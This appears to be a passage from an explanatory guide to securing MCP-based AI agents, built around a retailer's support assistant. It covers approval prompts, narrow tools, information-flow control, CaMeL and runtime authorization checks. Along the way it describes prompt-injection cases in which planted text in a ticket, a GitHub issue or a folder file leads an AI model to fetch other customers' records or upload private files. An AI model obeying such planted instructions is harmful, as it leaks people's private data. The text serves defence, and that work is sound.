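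A prompt must also appear before the action that needs approval. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a stranger's project included a command in its settings file, and Claude Code ran it at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer.

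### Confirmation during a call

The host's confirmation prompt can show only the information the host has, which is usually the tool's name and the model's arguments. The server often has access to more. If the retailer adds a refund tool, its server can look up the order, the customer's name and any earlier refunds before it requests confirmation.

Under the July 2026 revision, this works as follows:

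1. The client sends a `tools/call` request for the refund.
2. The server holds the refund back and returns a question, along with a string called `requestState` that lets it resume later.
3. The host shows the question to the user, and she answers.
4. The client sends the original call again under a new ID, adding the answer and the string.
5. The server checks both and issues the refund.

The server's result in step 2 might look like this:

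```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_refund": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Refund £240 for order 7713? This order has already had one refund.",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "confirm": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["confirm"]
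        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "eyJvcmRlciI6Ijc3MTMi..."
}
```

Servers could previously ask users questions only by sending the client a separate request while the first call was still open. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the protocol no longer supports that method. The new method also works for servers that keep no sessions. In the Model Context Protocol release announcement, Supabase's head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, says the company can now ask users to confirm a query that would delete data or the cost of a new project.

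A trustworthy server's code writes the approval question, so a misled model can't disguise a £240 refund as a routine status check. However, the `requestState` string passes through the client, and the Agentic AI Foundation says servers must treat it as if an attacker controlled it. Otherwise, someone could get approval for a £24 refund and change the amount to £240 in the string before returning it.

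The server also has to match each confirmation to the right client. In *Security* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user called AldiPower reports that ChatGPT sent a one-time confirmation code through a different connector from the one that had started the action. Both connectors led to the same server, which treated them as separate clients. This is a single, unconfirmed report, but a server can guard against the problem by accepting each code only from the client and user that started the action.

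The server can't verify that a person answered, because a host could fill in the form automatically. Some hosts can't show the question. Zuplo's *Messages API MCP connector*, a compatibility page checked on 31 July 2026, lists tool calls as the only MCP feature that Anthropic's connector for developers supports. If a client doesn't support confirmation, the server should refuse the refund.

### Narrow tools and read-only credentials

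A misled model can't use a tool it doesn't have or get a record the server won't return. The original `get_customer` accepts any customer number. A narrower version could take no number and return only the record of the customer who opened the current ticket. The server or another system outside the model has to enforce this limit, because a misled model could ignore an instruction in the tool description not to look up anyone else.

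The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit how often clients call their tools. A limit of two customer records per ticket would have reduced the theft in ticket 4907 from ten records to two, even if nobody had recognised the attack.

Read-only credentials prevent a misled model from changing or deleting records. Anthropic says companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that writes to a live system. However, read-only credentials would not have protected the customer records in ticket 4907, because the model only needed to read them.

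### Separate sessions for untrusted text

The retailer could have one model session read the ticket without access to any tools and fill in a form. A second session, which has the tools, would see only the form:

```json
{
  "category": "late_parcel",
  "order_number": "7713",
  "asks_for_refund": false
}
```

Ordinary code checks that the category is on a fixed list and that the order belongs to the customer. The planted paragraph could still make the first session choose the wrong category, but the session has no field for passing on an instruction to look up ten customers.

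A free-text summary could repeat the instruction, which would bring the problem back. But without a summary, the second session can't handle unusual requests. If a customer wants a replacement sent to her sister's address and the form has no field for that, an employee has to deal with it.

Each ticket also needs a new session. Otherwise, one ticket's instructions and customer data stay in the context while the model works on the next. The assistant's long-term memory needs protection too, since planted text saved there would return at the start of each new session.

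### Pinned definitions and sandboxed servers

A host can pin a tool by storing a hash of its approved definition, including the description, schema and annotations, and checking the current definition against that hash whenever it fetches the tool list. In Microsoft's invoice scenario, this would have blocked the new description before the model read it.

Pinning doesn't help if the approved description was already malicious, or if the server's code changes while the description stays the same, as in `postmark-mcp`. A company can prevent this on a local server by fixing its version, but it can't do so on a remote one. Pinning also blocks a tool after a legitimate correction to its description, until someone reviews the new text. If the retailer approved every change automatically to avoid this delay, it would lose the protection.

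A sandbox limits what a local server can do on its user's computer. In Invariant Labs' test, a server for adding numbers received a private key in one of its arguments. Without network access, that server could not have sent the key anywhere itself. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) proposes that developers declare which files, network addresses and programs each tool needs, so that the tool's container can block everything else. A sandbox doesn't limit the server's permissions in other systems, so a sandboxed server can still delete a database if it can connect to it and its credential allows deletion.

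A company should also check which parts of a product run inside the sandbox. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, but local MCP servers run outside it. Anthropic moved them out because they were harder to audit inside, broke when the virtual machine changed, and sometimes needed other programs on the computer. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. The virtual machine also kept companies' security software from seeing what Claude was doing. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but the logs don't provide live monitoring.

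### Outbound limits

A company can restrict an assistant's network access to a list of approved destinations. This would block a request to an unapproved website, but data can still leave through an approved one.

Claude Cowork had a list of allowed destinations, which included Anthropic's own API because the product can't work without it. Outside researchers placed a file containing instructions and an API key for the attacker's account in the user's folder. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy let the upload through because Anthropic's API was on the list.

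Anthropic now thinks of an approved domain as permission to use every function available there. Its new proxy accepts API requests only if they carry that virtual machine's own token, and rejects a key supplied by an attacker. If the retailer approved its email provider's domain, it would in effect allow email to anyone. A useful rule would also need to specify the account, the operation and the permitted recipients.

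### What a gateway can check

A gateway can block calls to `send_email` by checking the tool name in each request's header, though only for remote servers. The tool name alone may be ambiguous because two servers can both offer a tool called `search`. The Model Context Protocol specification warns that server names aren't necessarily unique either, so the blocking rule should also include the server's address.

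The gateway can check the arguments by opening the message or by using a feature that copies selected arguments into headers. A ticket number could be copied this way, but the specification advises against putting passwords or personal data in headers, because other network equipment can read them. Any component that relies on a header to make a decision must also make sure the header matches the message the server will act on.

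A gateway that judges each call separately would let the attack in ticket 4907 through, as the servers did. To block it, the gateway needs either a narrower rule for the customer tool or a record of earlier calls.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control restricts where data can go after a program has read it. In a simple version, the session has a confidentiality level *L*, which is either low or high. Each reading tool has a level *r* for its source, and each writing tool has a level *w* for its destination:

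- After a read, *L* becomes max(*L*, *r*).
- A write may go ahead only if *L* ≤ *w*.

One safeguard blocks the model from writing to any public destination once it has read confidential data. This works even if no one identifies the sentence that prompted the tool call.

Ntousakis built SAMOS, a gateway that uses such labels, for a master's thesis at Brown University. He illustrates it with the GitHub attack:

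1. An administrator registers the GitHub server with the gateway and labels the levels at which each tool reads and writes.
2. The host connects only to the gateway, which starts a session at the low level.
3. The user asks the assistant to deal with the issues in a public repository. The gateway lets the model read them and marks the session as public.
4. The model follows the planted issue and requests a file from a private repository.
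5. The gateway detects a request for private data from a public session and blocks it.

This policy is stricter than the simple version, which would allow the private read and block the later write to the public repository. It keeps the private data out of the context, but it would also stop a developer with a good reason to compare a public bug report with private code.

The labels are harder to assign than the example suggests, because the same GitHub tool can read both public and private files. Ntousakis suggests splitting the tool in two or having it report each file's level with the result. With the second method, the gateway receives the level only after the server has read the file, but it could still withhold the contents from the model.

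The thesis tests SAMOS on this one case and doesn't measure how many attacks it stops or how many legitimate tasks it blocks. It assumes that the tools are honest, that people label them correctly by hand, and that all calls pass through the gateway. SAMOS groups calls by MCP session, but the protocol dropped sessions two months later, so a gateway would now need an identifier from the host instead.

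Two levels are too few for the retailer. If `get_customer` is labelled high and `send_email` low, the gateway would stop the man from getting the ten records by email, but it would also stop the assistant from writing to the courier about the kettle. The reply tool is a bigger problem, because a low label would stop the assistant from telling a customer about her own order, while a high one would let it send her everyone else's. The labels would have to record who each piece of data belongs to.

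CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, tracks individual pieces of data in this way. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the fetched text, and writes a short program. For ticket 4907, the program might be:

```python
ticket = read_ticket("4907")
orders = list_orders(ticket.customer_id)
answer = text_model("Draft a reply", ticket, orders)
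reply_to_ticket("4907", answer)
```

A special interpreter runs the program. The second model, `text_model`, reads the ticket but has no tools, so the planted paragraph may spoil the wording of the reply but can't add ten lookups to the program. The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks this against the company's rules before each call.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants with tools, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, while an undefended system completed 84%. Someone has to write CaMeL's rules and may get them wrong. The design also works best when the request contains enough information to plan the work. "Please deal with ticket 4821" doesn't specify whether the job involves a late parcel or a forgotten password. The planning model can write a branch for each case it expects, but the plan then looks much like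 a conventional program.

### Checking each call against the task

The support assistant's credentials limit it to what Dana may do, but not to what she has asked for. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a program meant to enforce the limit of what she has asked for by checking each call before it leaves the host.

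At the start of a task, a trusted system supplies a grant, which lists the permitted actions, resources, purposes and conditions. The grant for finding a free slot in Alice's calendar might let the assistant read the calendar but not search her email or contact anyone. Let *B* be the authority that remains at a given point, starting with the grant. After the first step, a call *e* may go ahead only if all four conditions hold:

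allow(*e*) = LocalAllow(*e*) ∧ ValidOrigin(*e*) ∧ ValidLineage(*e*) ∧ NoMorePermissive(*e*, *B*)

The first condition is the ordinary permission check. The second requires every resource in the call to come from the grant or from a verified earlier result. The third requires the call to build on an accepted step in the same session. The fourth requires the call's action, resources, purpose and other details to stay within *B*. Accepted calls can narrow *B* but never widen it, and later calls can't build on a blocked one.

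For ticket 4907, the grant would cover the ticket, the man's own record and a reply to him. The program would block a lookup of customer 20318 because that number appears only in the ticket's text, not in the grant or a verified result. It would do so even though the customer exists and Dana is allowed to open the record.

The researchers compared their program with simpler checks. The best of these combined a list of approved tools with a record of the resources the task had already used.

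| Test | Missed by the new check | Missed by the best simpler check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,248 constructed workflows | 0 of 1,008 | 509 of 1,008 |
| 300 workflows planned by a language model | 16 of 223 | 74 of 237 |

The totals in the second row differ because blocking a call can prevent later ones from being reached. In a further test with a real MCP file server, the program blocked all nine calls it should have and prevented five harmful file changes that occurred without it. It takes less than 0.4 milliseconds for 99% of steps.

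The perfect result in the first row mainly shows that the program follows its rules, because Zhang and colleagues derived the correct answers from those same rules. The second row is more informative because the model that planned the workflows had no information about the rules. The program blocked no permitted calls in that test, but the researchers had left out decisions that depended on ambiguous text.

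The current version also accepts only one earlier step as the basis for a call, so it rejects a harmless summary that combines two separately authorised reports. It would probably have rejected the reply about the kettle too, because that reply combined an order with a policy document. Zhang and colleagues leave this limitation to future work.

The program also does not check whether the grant is too broad, so a grant that covers all customers would permit the ten lookups. Deriving a good grant from an open-ended request is difficult, but it is easier for support tickets because ordinary code can look up which customer opened each one.

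### The support assistant, redesigned

In a safer version of the retailer's assistant, Dana clicks a button next to a ticket. Ordinary code starts a new session, finds the customer who opened the ticket, and obtains a separate token for each server. The token for the customer server contains two extra fields:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "support-assistant" },
  "aud": "https://customers.retailer.example/mcp",
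  "scope": "customers:read",
  "ticket": "4907",
  "customer": "20317"
}
```

The tools no longer accept a ticket or customer number from the model, because the servers take both from the token:

| Original tool | Redesigned tool |
|---|---|
| `read_ticket` reads any ticket | Reads only the open ticket |
| `get_customer` reads any customer's record | Reads only the record of the ticket's customer, without staff notes |
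| `list_orders` reads any customer's orders | Reads only the orders of the ticket's customer |
| `search_documents` searches all internal documents | Searches only policies that customers may see |
| `reply_to_ticket` replies to any ticket | Drafts a reply to the open ticket, which Dana reads and sends |
| `send_email` writes to any address | Removed |

The assistant now has four reading tools and one sending tool, so the number of possible flows falls from 4 × 2 = 8 to 4 × 1 = 4. The improvement is greater than this halving, because the flow from `get_customer` to `reply_to_ticket` used to cover every customer and now covers one. Three of the four flows return the customer's own information to him, and the fourth sends him a policy he is already allowed to read.

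Even if ticket 4907 misleads this assistant, every call to `get_customer` returns only the man's own record, and the assistant has no tool for sending anything to his other address.

This depends on the retailer knowing who opened the ticket. If the contact form lets anyone type in a customer number, the man can enter 20318 as his own. The assistant would then draft a reply to him containing another customer's details, even though every control worked as designed. The retailer should therefore take the number from the customer's login, or check that he controls the email address on the account.

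A misled model can still draft a reply that promises a refund the customer isn't owed or leaves out something important. It could also misreport the policy as requiring a refund, which might lead Dana to issue one herself. If an attacker has planted text in a policy document, the model might put a link to a fake login page in replies to honest customers. Dana's review may catch some of this, because she now gets one approval request per ticket instead of six and knows how to judge a reply to a customer. But she may still stop reading carefully after reviewing many replies.

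The retailer also loses some useful work the assistant could have done. The assistant can't write to the courier about the late kettle, so Dana has to do it. The assistant also can't look up an order that a customer's sister placed from her own account, or check whether other customers have reported the same fault.

A narrow tool could bring back the message to the courier. The model would choose one of the customer's orders, and ordinary code would send that order's parcel number in a fixed message to the courier's known address. This brings the count back to 4 × 2 = 8 flows, but the four new ones can carry little more than a report that a parcel is late. A misled model could still annoy the courier with false reports.

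For questions about many customers, the retailer could provide a second assistant that can read all the tickets but has no sending tools, so it has no flows by this count. Its host would also have to block outside images and links, since a web address can carry data out. Dana could use this assistant to find out how many kettles were late in October, but she would have to write to the customers herself.
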